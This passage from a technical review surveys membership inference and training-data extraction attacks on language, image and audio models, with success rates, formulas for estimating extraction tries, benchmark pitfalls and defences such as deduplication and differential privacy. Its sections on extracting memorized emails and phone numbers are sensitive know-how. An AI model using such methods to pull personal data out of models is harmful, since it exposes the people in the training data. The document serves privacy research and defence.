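| 4 to 6 photographs of an object | Full | 15% / 36% | 25% / 45% |
| 4 to 6 photographs of an object | LoRA | 1% / 5% | 4% / 18% |
| Models shared online | Full | 4% / 20% | 13% / 38% |
| Models shared online | LoRA | 0% / 4% | 2% / 11% |

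The attack was more successful in every row when the attacker also had the base model. According to the paper's summary, the attack recovers about 20% of the fine-tuning data in most cases, but that figure is closer to the results under the looser rule. When there are several photographs of one object, a loose rule might also count a new picture of the object as a copy.

The attack assumes the attacker knows the captions and the number of training images. Wu and colleagues show that an attacker can partly recover the captions from the change in the weights. They also found that extraction became harder as the fine-tuning set grew. The results for models shared online come from only ten models.

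### How many tries does it take?

Tests of word-for-word memorization usually have the language model write one continuation, choosing the most likely token at each step. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that this can miss text that would appear if the attacker tried a few times.

In one example, a Pythia model with 12 billion weights had to continue a passage for 50 tokens. Its first choice was correct for the first 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only its second choice. A model that always picks its first choice gets that token wrong and never returns to the original text. When the model picked at random among the most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of writing all 50 correctly.

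If one try succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − q)^n

and the number of tries needed to reach a given p is

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

With q = 0.162, about 13 tries give a 90% chance of success. With q = 0.00001, it takes about 230,000.

A researcher who knows the passage doesn't have to generate thousands of continuations to find q. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of its token probabilities, which is the same as

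q = exp(−number of tokens × average loss)

This holds when the model samples directly from its own probabilities. If the sampling method changes them, for example by excluding unlikely tokens, the calculation has to use the changed probabilities. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues checked the method on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the predicted and observed success rates matched well.

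One study found that the usual single-try test underestimates extraction, especially for larger models and more heavily repeated text. It doesn't set a safe number of tries, because a developer might accept a risk of leaking a common phrase but not the same risk of leaking a phone number. A limit on queries can make some attacks impractical, but it doesn't restrict someone who has downloaded the weights.

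The formula gives the chance that the right text appears somewhere among the outputs, but the attacker still has to recognise it. That may be easy for a credit card number, which the attacker can check elsewhere, but much harder for a sentence from a private letter.

### Emails and books

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare ordinary left-to-right language models with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in any order over one or more steps.

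They trained one model of each kind, each with 1.1 billion weights, on the same data and then fine-tuned both for one epoch on emails from the company Enron. They also fine-tuned LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights. The attacker had the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number and 10,000 tries to generate it. The table shows how many of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers the attacker had at least a 50% chance of extracting. A 50% chance over 10,000 tries requires a success rate of about 1 in 14,400 per try.

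| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, 1.1 billion weights | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion, all tokens in one step | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion, one token per step | 16 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 8 billion, all tokens in one step | 9 | 7 |
| Diffusion, 8 billion, one token per step | 179 | 23 |

Filling in one token at a time helps extraction because each correct token makes the next one easier to predict. Suppose a model gives "Maria" a 50% probability as the first name and "Lopez" a 50% probability as the surname, but the probability of "Lopez" rises to 98% once "Maria" is filled in. The model has a 25% chance of producing the full name if it fills in both at once, and a 49% chance if it fills in the first name first. Luo and colleagues prove that filling in fewer tokens per step can't lower the chance of an exact copy when the order stays fixed, assuming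 that more correct context never makes a correct token less likely.

The smaller diffusion model leaked far less than the left-to-right model of the same size. This may be partly because the test gave the attacker only the text before the address. This matches how a left-to-right model trains, but a diffusion model learns to fill random gaps using the text on both sides. An attacker who also had the text after the address might do better against a diffusion model.

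In 2025, Cooper and colleagues used probabilistic extraction to study copyrighted books in open-weight models. Luo and colleagues report that some books were memorized so thoroughly that the method allowed almost complete reconstruction. The results vary by model and book, and Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, warn against general claims about how much AI models memorize. Other researchers have extracted training text from deployed chat models.

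Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into the training data of Hubble models and found that popularity made little difference to memorization, even though other training documents quote and discuss popular books. The model with 1 billion weights memorized both kinds about equally well, and the one with 8 billion was only slightly better at reproducing passages from the popular books.

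The number of tries may also matter in court. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract.

### Knowing part of the answer

What an attacker already knows about a person can make a large difference. Wei and colleagues tested this with the artificial biographies they had inserted into Hubble's training data. Each biography listed details such as a nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth and email address. To find the person's university, for example, the attacker could give the model:

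- the whole biography except the university
- everything that came before the university
- only the person's name and nationality
- only the name

For the model with 8 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the attacker with the most information was right almost every time about biographies that appeared only 16 times in the training data. Accuracy was much lower when the attacker had only the name.

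In the first version of the attack, the attacker uses the loss to choose the right university from a list instead of asking the model to write it, so this version is not extraction in the strict sense. Some answers are also partly guessable because Wei and colleagues chose names to suit people's nationalities.

Part of the advantage comes from having fewer tokens left to extract. A model trained on the invented 20-token address has an e^−40 chance of generating all of it, but an attacker who already knows the first 18 tokens needs only the last two. If those two tokens have an average loss of 2.0, the chance of generating both is e^−4, or about 2%, and 125 tries give a 90% chance of success. Context the model saw in training can also help by lowering the loss on the missing tokens.

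A model can also contain information that the obvious question doesn't reveal but the reverse question does. Wei and colleagues inserted chat conversations in which each username was paired with a description of the person's interests and circumstances. Given a username, the model chose the right description from ten at close to the rate expected from guessing. Given the description, the larger model picked the right username up to 34% of the time for conversations that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing.

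### Does a high membership score mean an example is extractable?

Hayes and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 passages that LiRA had ranked as most likely to be in the training set of their 140-million-weight model. Of these, 713 were in the training set. The researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly.

None of the 713 members was practical to extract. The easiest had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being extracted in a single try, so an attacker would need about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. The model gave the right token in this passage a probability of about 79% on average, but extraction required getting 50 tokens in a row right, which is unlikely at that rate.

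Membership inference relies on the difference between a model's loss on an example with and without training on it, while extraction requires the loss itself to be very low. To have a 90% chance of extracting 50 tokens within 10,000 tries, the model must assign the right token an average probability of about 85%.

The two invented examples from the first section show that membership risk can differ from extraction risk. The loss on the address gave good evidence of membership, but an attacker who had none of the address to use as a prompt would need about 540 million billion tries for a 90% chance of extracting it. The stock legal phrase had a loss of 0.90 with training and 0.91 without. If the phrase is 10 tokens long, the same chance of producing it would take about 19,000 tries with the trained model and about 21,000 with a model that had never trained on the document. Producing the phrase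 therefore reveals almost nothing about the training data.

Extraction is strong evidence of membership only when the model would be very unlikely to produce the text without training on it. For example, a model is unlikely to write out a long random identifier by chance. But evidence of membership doesn't show that a text can be extracted, because an attacker can detect that a model trained on an identifier even if the model can't write it out.

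Experiments on larger models and on images also suggest that membership usually becomes detectable before training examples can be extracted. In Hubble's larger model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages inserted four times had a measurably lower loss than passages left out of training, but a test of word-for-word reproduction showed no difference until passages were inserted 16 times. With diffusion models trained on half of CIFAR-10, LiRA detected more than 70% of members at a 1% false positive rate, while a million outputs from similar models contained copies of only about 2.5% of the dataset.

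Duplicates can make a membership test rank images in the opposite order to their extraction risk. They were the hardest CIFAR-10 images for LiRA to detect, because removing one copy from the training set left another behind, yet they are often the easiest to extract. An auditor who tests one copy at a time could rank an image among the safest when it is one of the most likely to appear in the model's outputs. Testing all the copies together, as Wei and colleagues did with Hubble, avoids this problem.

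Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership scores and extraction, but their test had little chance of finding one because they examined only the passages with the highest membership scores, in a small model from which almost nothing could be extracted. In a larger model that can reproduce some passages, those passages might also have high membership scores. Testing this would require running an attack with many reference models against a model of that size.

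## Why do published attack scores disagree?

The same attack can look almost perfect in one test and nearly useless in another. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk et al., 2023) tested several attacks on Stable Diffusion. After the model was fine-tuned on 633 Pokémon pictures, one attack detected 99.5% of members at a 1% false positive rate. On the released model, the same attack detected 2.4% of images from the original training data at the same false positive rate.

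Part of the disagreement reflects real differences in leakage, which increases with small datasets and repeated training. Scores also differ because papers choose test examples differently, run attacks of different strengths and try to detect different things.

### When an attack detects the date

Developers of large models rarely hold back a random part of their data, so researchers have often collected non-members from the same source afterwards. In WikiMIA, a widely used test set, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages dated after the start of 2023. An attack can do well on it by distinguishing recent pages from older ones.

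Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much this matters. They ran five attacks on Pythia models, using the training and test portions of the Pile, the text collection used to train those models. No attack reached an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except code. They then kept the Wikipedia members, which dated from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards. The table shows the AUC for the model with 12 billion weights.

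| Attack | Original non-members | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Loss on the least likely tokens | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss minus another model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |

The model was the same in both columns, so extra leakage can't explain the increase. Newer articles contain names and phrases that were less common in the training data, which raises the model's loss on them. Only 13.9% of the newer articles' seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data, compared with 32.5% or 39.3% for the original non-members (the paper gives both figures).

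*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) ran "blind" attacks, which never query the model, on eight published test sets. The blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight. Four of the comparisons are below.

| Test set | False positive rate | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
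| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Captioned images (LAION-mi) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers one month apart | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

On WikiMIA, the blind attack learned which words were typical of each group. The Gutenberg books all dated from 1850 to 1910, but the website had reformatted its book headers between the two collections, for example by changing a link from ".htm" to ".html". The research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from just one month earlier to contain "GPT-4" or a file name linked to a conference deadline.

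Dubiński and colleagues built the LAION-mi test set for their fairer test of Stable Diffusion. They worked hard to match members and non-members, but the non-members' captions were machine translations into English, and some members' captions contained odd characters that the translation software never produced.

When a blind attack succeeds, we can't tell from the published attacks' scores whether those attacks used any information from the model. A mismatch between members and non-members can also hide a leak, for example if the non-members happen to be easier to predict, so the 2.4% for Stable Diffusion isn't reliable either.

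### Letting chance decide

The remedy is to choose at random which examples the model trains on. *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) recommends three ways to do this: random training and test splits, random sequences inserted into the training data, and fine-tuning on a random part of a smaller dataset. It also discusses statistical corrections for data collected later. The Hubble experiments used random insertion.

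Cleaning the data after the split can undo the randomisation. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document that occurs twice. If both copies land in the training set, removing duplicates there leaves one. If both land in the test set, and the researchers check that set only against the training data, both remain. The two sets then differ for reasons unrelated to the model. On some versions of Duan and colleagues' benchmark, a classifier that only counted words separated the two sets with an AUC of up to 0.86.

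Wang and colleagues avoided this by using the order of training. Pythia's developers removed duplicates and shuffled the data before training, and they published both the order and the intermediate models. The researchers took the model saved at step 97,000, just before the end of the first epoch, and counted text from before that step as members and text from after it as non-members. Blind classifiers got AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, close to the 0.5 expected on a fair test.

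Six published attacks then did no better, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The standard error was about 0.013, so these results rule out a strong average signal for these attacks, but a true AUC of 0.52 could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Fairer tests of large image generators

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, ran a similar check on images by attacking Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two sets of non-members. One set came from MS-COCO, a separate photograph collection that earlier papers had used, and the other came from the same web collection as the members. Each cell gives the AUC and then the TPR at 1% FPR for a loss-based attack.

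| Attack | Non-members from MS-COCO | Non-members from the same collection |
|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 0.699 / 28.9% | 0.523 / 1.3% |
| PIA | 0.762 / 31.2% | 0.535 / 1.3% |
| PFAMI | 0.587 / 21.2% | 0.510 / 1.6% |

On two other large generators, the same three attacks had AUCs between 0.498 and 0.518.

Liang and You also tested Pang and colleagues' gradient attack, which had detected nearly all members of a small CIFAR-10 training set. The attack made no mistakes on the images used to train its classifier, so reporting only that score would have made it look perfect. On images the classifier hadn't been trained on, it detected 55% to 89% of members across the three large generators but wrongly flagged 10% to 43% of non-members.

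Some of the remaining success may come from differences between the member and non-member pictures. On Kohaku-XL, a generator of comic-style images, the gradient attack flagged 57% of members and 42% of non-members. A blind image classifier flagged 42% of members and 31% of non-members. With 2,500 images in each group, the classifier's 11-point difference is too large to be chance, so the split was probably not as random as Liang and You believed.

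### Weak attacks and unstable ones

A low score can mean that the model leaks little or that the attack is poor. Wang and colleagues did not run LiRA, because it would have required training many reference models from scratch. Hayes and colleagues trained such models, and LiRA had modest success on language models trained for one epoch.

Published scores differ partly because papers use different numbers of reference models. In tests on a model with 140 million weights, going from 1 reference model to 8 raised LiRA's AUC by 13.3%. Going from 8 to 64 raised it by another 7.6%, and the gains had almost stopped by 128. A paper that uses one or two reference models can therefore understate the leak considerably.

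Attack scores also depend on the quality of the reference model. Duan and colleagues used other developers' models as references, and most worked badly. Large web collections overlap, so a reference model may also have trained on the candidate text. Its loss on that text would then be low as well, and subtracting it would remove the signal the attacker needs.

Differences between the models probably explain some of the disagreement, along with attack strength. By step 97,000, the Pythia models had trained on about 200 billion tokens, which is more than 70 tokens per weight even for the largest model Wang and colleagues tested. Hayes and colleagues used 20 tokens per weight as their standard. Nobody has run LiRA with 128 reference models on Pythia, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the attack and how much from the model.

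LiRA's result for a passage can also change from one training run to the next. One cause is the random seed, which sets the order of the training data. If LiRA flags a passage in 54% of the models trained on it, and the runs are independent, its results for two such models will agree only about half the time. An average over thousands of passages varies much less between runs.

The choice of test examples adds more noise. Dubiński and colleagues found that some random splits of their images gave results almost ten times as good as others, so they averaged over 100 subsets. Each had 500 non-members, so a 1% FPR means wrongly labelling five of them as members.

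### Targets that are easy to attack

Many high attack scores come from models that few companies would release. In the earlier diffusion experiments that Liang and You reviewed, models were typically trained on 8,000 to 50,000 images for 300 to 4,096 epochs. The large generators in their own tests were trained for one epoch.

In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) proved that, for attacks using CLIP's similarity scores, the expected difference between members and non-members shrinks at least as fast as the number of epochs divided by the number of training examples. CLIP matches pictures with captions and doesn't generate anything, but the reasoning is relevant here. When Gomez enlarged the training set and kept the other settings fixed, one attack's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.51.

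Researchers can also make the attack easier by using reference models that match the target too closely. They often split one dataset in two, then train target and reference models with identical code. Wu and Cao point out that a real attacker would struggle to imitate the target this well while also finding similar data it was not trained on. The 2026 critical review by Jebreel and colleagues cites evidence that false positives rise when the reference data differ from the target's.

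### How much of the threat is real?

Jebreel and colleagues build on these complaints to argue that membership attacks in general shouldn't be treated as a serious threat. They ask whether an attack works on a model that isn't overfitted and is accurate enough to deploy, and whether it reliably identifies training records with a reasonable amount of computation. None of the attacks they reviewed met all four conditions on any dataset.

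Their review covers classifiers, and the earlier discussion of overfitting described its findings on that condition. The other three also excluded many results:

- In 38 of the 50 cases with enough information, the target's accuracy was more than 5% below the best known.
- The reviewers could confirm reliable accusations in only 16 of 61 cases. They required a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten was a member.
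- Eight of the 13 attacks were expensive, usually because they needed at least two extra models.

The reliability condition excludes some strong results because precision falls when members are rare. In one test of LiRA on shopping records, precision would be 97.6% if half the candidates were members but 82% if only a tenth were.

The review also argues that an attacker can be certain about someone's private attribute only if the training data cover the whole population, because otherwise the matching record might belong to somebody else. But then membership is not secret, because everyone is in the data. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that defences such as differential privacy reduce accuracy too much for the protection they give.

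The paradox doesn't apply to the HIV clinic example from the first section, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis. The review mentions such cases but gives them little weight in its conclusions.

Auditors deliberately make their tests unrealistic to find out how bad a leak could be, whether or not an ordinary outsider could exploit it. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) explains that average-case attacks miss the risk to the most exposed record. Audits therefore give the attacker extra help, such as the original dataset and the best threshold.

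Such tests can also check a mathematical promise. In its simplest form, differential privacy with a parameter ε guarantees that

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

With ε = 1, no attack can detect more than 2.7% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If an auditor repeatedly detects 5% at that rate, and chance can't explain it, the developer's claim of ε = 1 is false. A successful attack gives a lower bound on the privacy loss (*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, 2026).

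Hayes and colleagues treat LiRA's success as an upper limit for weaker attacks. This is sensible in practice, but a better attack could exceed that limit. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple problems, such as estimating an average, any successful attacker needs far more data from the population than the model was trained on. Experiments usually give the attacker much less data than that, so they may understate what a well-informed attacker could do.

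Jebreel and colleagues are right that an audit score is not the probability that a stranger will expose someone. Their argument against defences is weaker because it relies on the failure of attacks that researchers have already tried.

### One example or a whole collection?

Papers can also disagree because they test for different things. Most attacks test whether an exact text was in the training data, which can be too narrow. Duan and colleagues replaced one random token in passages that Pythia had trained on. With the threshold set to flag 10% of real non-members, their reference-model attack flagged fewer than 1% of these altered passages, even though almost every word came from the training data.

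Dataset inference tests whether a model trained on a given collection of data, rather than on a single example. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, applied it to four models that generate sound or music.

1. The tester gathers the suspected examples and an equal number of known non-members from the same source.
2. The tester runs several membership attacks on every example.
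3. The tester combines the results into one score per example.
4. A statistical test checks whether the suspected examples score higher on average than chance would explain, with a 1% limit on false alarms.

Averaging reduces the noise. If the two groups' average scores differ by d standard deviations and each group has n examples, the test statistic is roughly

t ≈ d × √(n/2)

Let d be the gap between the average attack scores of members and non-members, in standard deviations, and n the number of examples tested. d√(n/2) has to exceed about 2.3, so n must be at least about 11/d². An attack with an AUC of 0.556 has a d of about 0.2, so it is almost useless on one example but reaches the threshold with about 270.

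| Model | Training data | Best AUC on one example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | 4,000 hours | 0.553 | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files | 0.517 | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.548 | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.705 | 20 |

The formula gives about 20 for TANGO, which matches the researchers' result. It is less accurate for the other models, partly because dataset inference combines several attacks and the table shows only the best one. A paper on AudioLDM2 could therefore correctly report both results close to guessing for single clips and a reliable result for 300 clips.

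Proboszcz and colleagues note that an individual artist is unlikely to have enough songs to reach most of these numbers, though a media company could. An artist could cut songs into short clips, but clips from one song resemble each other, and the test assumes independent examples.

Averaging also amplifies any mismatch between the two groups. If an artist's unreleased recordings differ slightly in style from the released ones, a test on enough recordings will produce a significant result even if the model trained on neither group. Wu and Cao warn that this could cause many false positives. Even a correct positive result is less specific than one from a membership attack, because it doesn't identify which recordings the developer used.

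### What a paper should report

Before readers can believe that access, training length or dataset size changed an attack's success, they need to know:

- how the researchers chose members and non-members, and how well a blind classifier separates them
- exactly what the attacker could see, how many reference models the attacker had and how closely these matched the target
- the number of distinct training examples, passes and update steps, and which of these stayed fixed while another changed
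- whether the researchers set the threshold, or trained the attack's classifier, on different examples from those they scored
- how much the result varied between training runs, and how many non-members lie behind any low false positive rate
- whether the attack tested a passage, a person's records or a whole collection

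## Which of these factors can a developer use to reduce the risk?

A developer controls what it releases, how it trains the model and what data it uses. Restricting access makes it harder to find what the model has stored about its training examples, while changing the training or the data can reduce how much it stores. Differential privacy also reduces what the model stores, and is the only one of these measures with a proven limit on attacks.

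### Restricting access

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block attacks that need gradients and, for image generators, attacks that need the loss. If someone finds a new attack, the company can limit queries, filter outputs or shut the service down.

None of this is possible once the company has published the weights. Anyone may have downloaded a copy, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. People who have one can run it offline, without filters or query limits, and can try attacks invented after its release. *VaultGemma* (2025), a Google report on a privately trained language model, warns that open weights greatly increase the risk of extraction.

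A developer can sometimes withhold part of a model without making it less useful. Users don't need a GAN's discriminator to generate images or records, and attackers without access to it did much worse in Chen and colleagues' tests on patient records.

Withholding a language model's token probabilities does little to prevent the extraction of strongly memorized text, because an attacker can estimate the text's probability by counting how often it appears. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a prompt with someone's phone number, the number will appear about 50 times in 1,000 tries. Counting doesn't work for text that the model almost never writes, like the invented address discussed earlier, so withholding probabilities does hide faint signs that such text was in the training data. The drawback is that some users need the probabilities to judge how confident the model is.

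Similarly, an image service can return only finished pictures and refuse partly noised images as input. This blocks the gray-box attacks described earlier, but it also rules out editing tools that add noise to a user's picture and then remove it.

### Making the outputs less revealing

A developer can also change how the model generates, for example by using fewer denoising steps in a diffusion model. This made the black-box attack by Matsumoto and colleagues less successful on CelebA, as described earlier. The table adds their CIFAR-10 results and the detection rates, again for models trained on 600 images.

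| Steps | CIFAR-10: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | FID | CelebA: AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.986 | 92.8% | 23 | 0.966 | 87.7% | 12 |
| 20 | 0.931 | 77.5% | 29 | 0.762 | 47.3% | 34 |
| 10 | 0.781 | 51.2% | 46 | 0.539 | 15.0% | 101 |

Fewer steps also made the images worse. Even at 10 steps, where the AUC on CelebA was close to that of random guessing, the attacker could detect 15% of members at a 1% false positive rate, or about 90 of the 600 people's photographs. The researchers think each pass through the network makes the image reflect the training more strongly.

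Adding more randomness between the steps was a worse trade-off between privacy and image quality. On CIFAR-10, one such setting raised the FID from 29 to 90 but left the AUC almost unchanged, at 0.929. Neither setting protects a model whose weights are public, because the attacker can choose 50 steps.

Language models have a comparable setting, the sampling method, which developers often restrict to the most likely next tokens to make text more coherent. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that the more a sampling method favoured likely tokens, the more training text the model reproduced word for word. Sampling from a wider range of tokens reduces copying but may make the text less coherent.

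### Stopping early and ordering the data

Stopping training early doesn't reduce image quality if the model has already stopped improving, as in the period when Bonnaire and colleagues' diffusion models made good images without copying. But a developer who stops when quality is best may stop too late to protect privacy. Nasr and colleagues used early stopping to choose the CIFAR-10 models with the best FID. Those models still copied 1,280 training images, and stopping sooner would have made the images worse.

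Training for fewer epochs still leaves text that appears many times in the data at much higher risk than text that appears once. For a language model with 117 million weights, Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of epochs roughly tripled how often the model regenerated training sequences, whether they were rare or common. Yet the model regenerated a sequence that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Halving the epochs would cut both rates to about a third, so the ratio between them would stay about the same.

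Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training, since their Hubble models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. This needs no extra computation, but the developer has to know which text is sensitive and keep it out of later training, including any second epoch. The developer must also avoid publishing versions of the model saved early in training, which may still contain text the final model has forgotten.

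Changing the order of the training text reduces the risk but also shifts it to whichever text comes last. A developer could finish with text that contains little personal information. A hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on patient records can't do this, because the model is trained on those records last.

### Removing duplicates

Adding more data can reduce each person's influence on the model, as the earlier experiments showed, but a developer with a few thousand records may have no more to add. Developers can remove duplicates from a dataset of any size.

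In the test described earlier, Nasr and colleagues removed duplicates from CIFAR-10, which reduced the number of copied images by only 23%. They expected a larger effect on models such as Stable Diffusion, where copying depended more on duplicates.

Removing duplicates from the training data had a much larger effect on language models. Web text is very repetitive. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained after such repeats were removed produced memorized text a tenth as often, and they needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

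Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models with 1.5 billion weights, one trained on C4 and the other on a version without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. They then used three membership tests to try to separate copied sequences from new ones.

| | Original C4 | Repeats removed |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training sequences reproduced | 1,427,212 | 68,090 |
| AUC, compared with how well the text compresses | 0.76 | 0.67 |
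| AUC, compared with the same text in lower case | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| AUC, compared with a reference model | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Removing duplicates from the training data cut the number of reproduced sequences by a factor of 21, but the best membership test worked almost as well as before. The researchers suggest that the few sequences a model still copies after deduplication may be unusual and therefore easier to recognise. Deduplication therefore protects many people whose text appears repeatedly, but may do little for someone whose only record is unusual.

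Deduplication fails for some of the most repeated text. In their 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues prompted models trained with and without exact repeats. Deduplication reduced the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences that originally appeared fewer than 35 times, but it didn't help for those that appeared more than about 100 times. They suspect that it missed some copies.

Later work supports that suspicion. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how well an attack could detect test sequences that had each been inserted ten times into a model's training data. Replacing four tokens in the copies lowered the attack's AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87, but copies with changes that small can get past a filter that looks for exact repeats of 50 tokens. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) reports that copies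 with 10% of their content changed had 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies. In real training data, sequences with 1,000 exact copies also had more than 20,000 near copies.

This may explain why deduplication helped so little with Pythia. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that attackers could extract only slightly less text after deduplication, and attributes this to a filter that was too coarse. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes a membership attack that uses the model's internal attention signals and worked nearly as well on the deduplicated Pythia models as on the originals. That result is less certain, because mismatched test sets have inflated the measured success of other attacks on Pythia.

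*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) found that even with a stricter filter, related articles left in the training data can still leave a trace in the model. The researchers removed news articles with a similarity score of at least 0.8, retrained the model and tested articles it had not trained on. If a less similar relative of a tested article remained in the training data, the attack wrongly called the tested article a member 92% to 99% of the time, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of non-members. These rates may be lower in other settings, because this model had strongly memorized its small fine-tuning set.

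A developer could filter more aggressively to remove these related passages too. But repetition also helps models learn facts, and deleting more varied passages removes more useful information.

### How differential privacy works

All the measures so far make known attacks less successful, but the developer has to test by how much. Differential privacy limits in advance how successful any attack can be.

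Consider two training sets that are identical except that one contains Ana's record. Training involves random choices, so each set could lead to many different models. Training is differentially private if, for every possible group of models,

probability of a model in the group with Ana ≤ e^ε × probability without Ana + δ

and the same holds with the two sets swapped. The smaller ε is, the harder it is to tell the two cases apart. The term δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the e^ε limit, and developers set it very close to zero.

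The usual way to achieve this is a noisy form of training called differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each update has five steps:

1. The developer picks a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. The developer computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. If a gradient's overall size exceeds a limit C, the developer shrinks it to C. This is called clipping.
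4. The developer adds up the gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of C times a chosen noise level.
5. The developer divides the total by the batch size and updates the weights.

Clipping keeps Ana's record from changing the total by more than C, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. Patterns shared by many examples add up across the batch while the noise stays the same size, so the model can still learn them. This is why private training works best with very large batches.

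### How data and training length affect ε

For a given δ, the privacy loss grows roughly as

ε ∝ (batch size / n) × √(number of steps) / noise level

where n is the number of training examples. The first factor is Ana's chance of being in any one batch. The square root appears because an attacker can combine faint evidence from many updates, just as dataset inference combines faint evidence from many examples.

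Suppose a developer trains on 50,000 examples in batches of 500 for 10,000 steps, which is 100 epochs. The first two factors multiply to 0.01 × 100 = 1. What happens with 100,000 examples depends on what else stays fixed:

- With the same number of steps, the product is 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so doubling the data halves ε.
- With the same number of epochs, training takes 20,000 steps and the product is 0.005 × 141 = 0.71. Doubling the data divides ε by only about 1.4.

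The formula thus puts a number on a problem from the earlier experiments, where dataset size and the number of passes changed together.

The rule is too rough for calculating ε itself, so developers use specialised software. It is especially inaccurate when there is little noise. In one experiment in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), doubling the noise level from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced ε from 30 to 6 instead of halving it.

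Their figures also show how much a large dataset helps. On their small set of invented facts, a noise level of 0.7 gave an ε of 13. Google trained VaultGemma with slightly less noise, 0.61, and achieved an ε of 2. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, divided into sequences of 1,024 tokens. Even with about 518,000 sequences in a batch, each sequence had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being selected at any step.

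### What the guarantee means for an attacker

The limit on attacks from the previous section follows directly from the definition. Take the group of models that would lead an attacker to answer "Ana is a member". The probability of getting such a model with Ana's record is the true positive rate, and the probability without it is the false positive rate. Therefore

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The limit stays the same even if the attacker has the weights, unlimited computing power and every other training record, because it applies to the trained model itself and so to anything an attacker could calculate from it. The table ignores δ, which is about one in ten billion for VaultGemma.

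| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest possible TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.07% |
| 8 | practically no limit | 30% |
| 16 | practically no limit | practically no limit |

With ε = 8, the formula allows an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members to detect almost every real member, so the label "differentially private" means little without the value of ε. Real attacks may detect far fewer members than these limits allow, and noise can make them fail even when ε is large, but then the evidence for the protection again comes from experiments rather than the formula.

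### Who or what the guarantee protects

The developer chooses the unit of data that a differential privacy guarantee covers. For VaultGemma, the unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. A person whose details appear in several sequences gets a weaker guarantee.

Repeated documents also weaken the guarantee of differential privacy. According to *VaultGemma*, some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each repeated sequence as a separate unit. In general, ε grows in proportion to the number of copies, so seven copies raise it from 2 to 14. At a 1% false positive rate, that leaves practically no limit on an attack's true positive rate. Kandpal and colleagues argue that developers still need to remove duplicates when they train with differential privacy.

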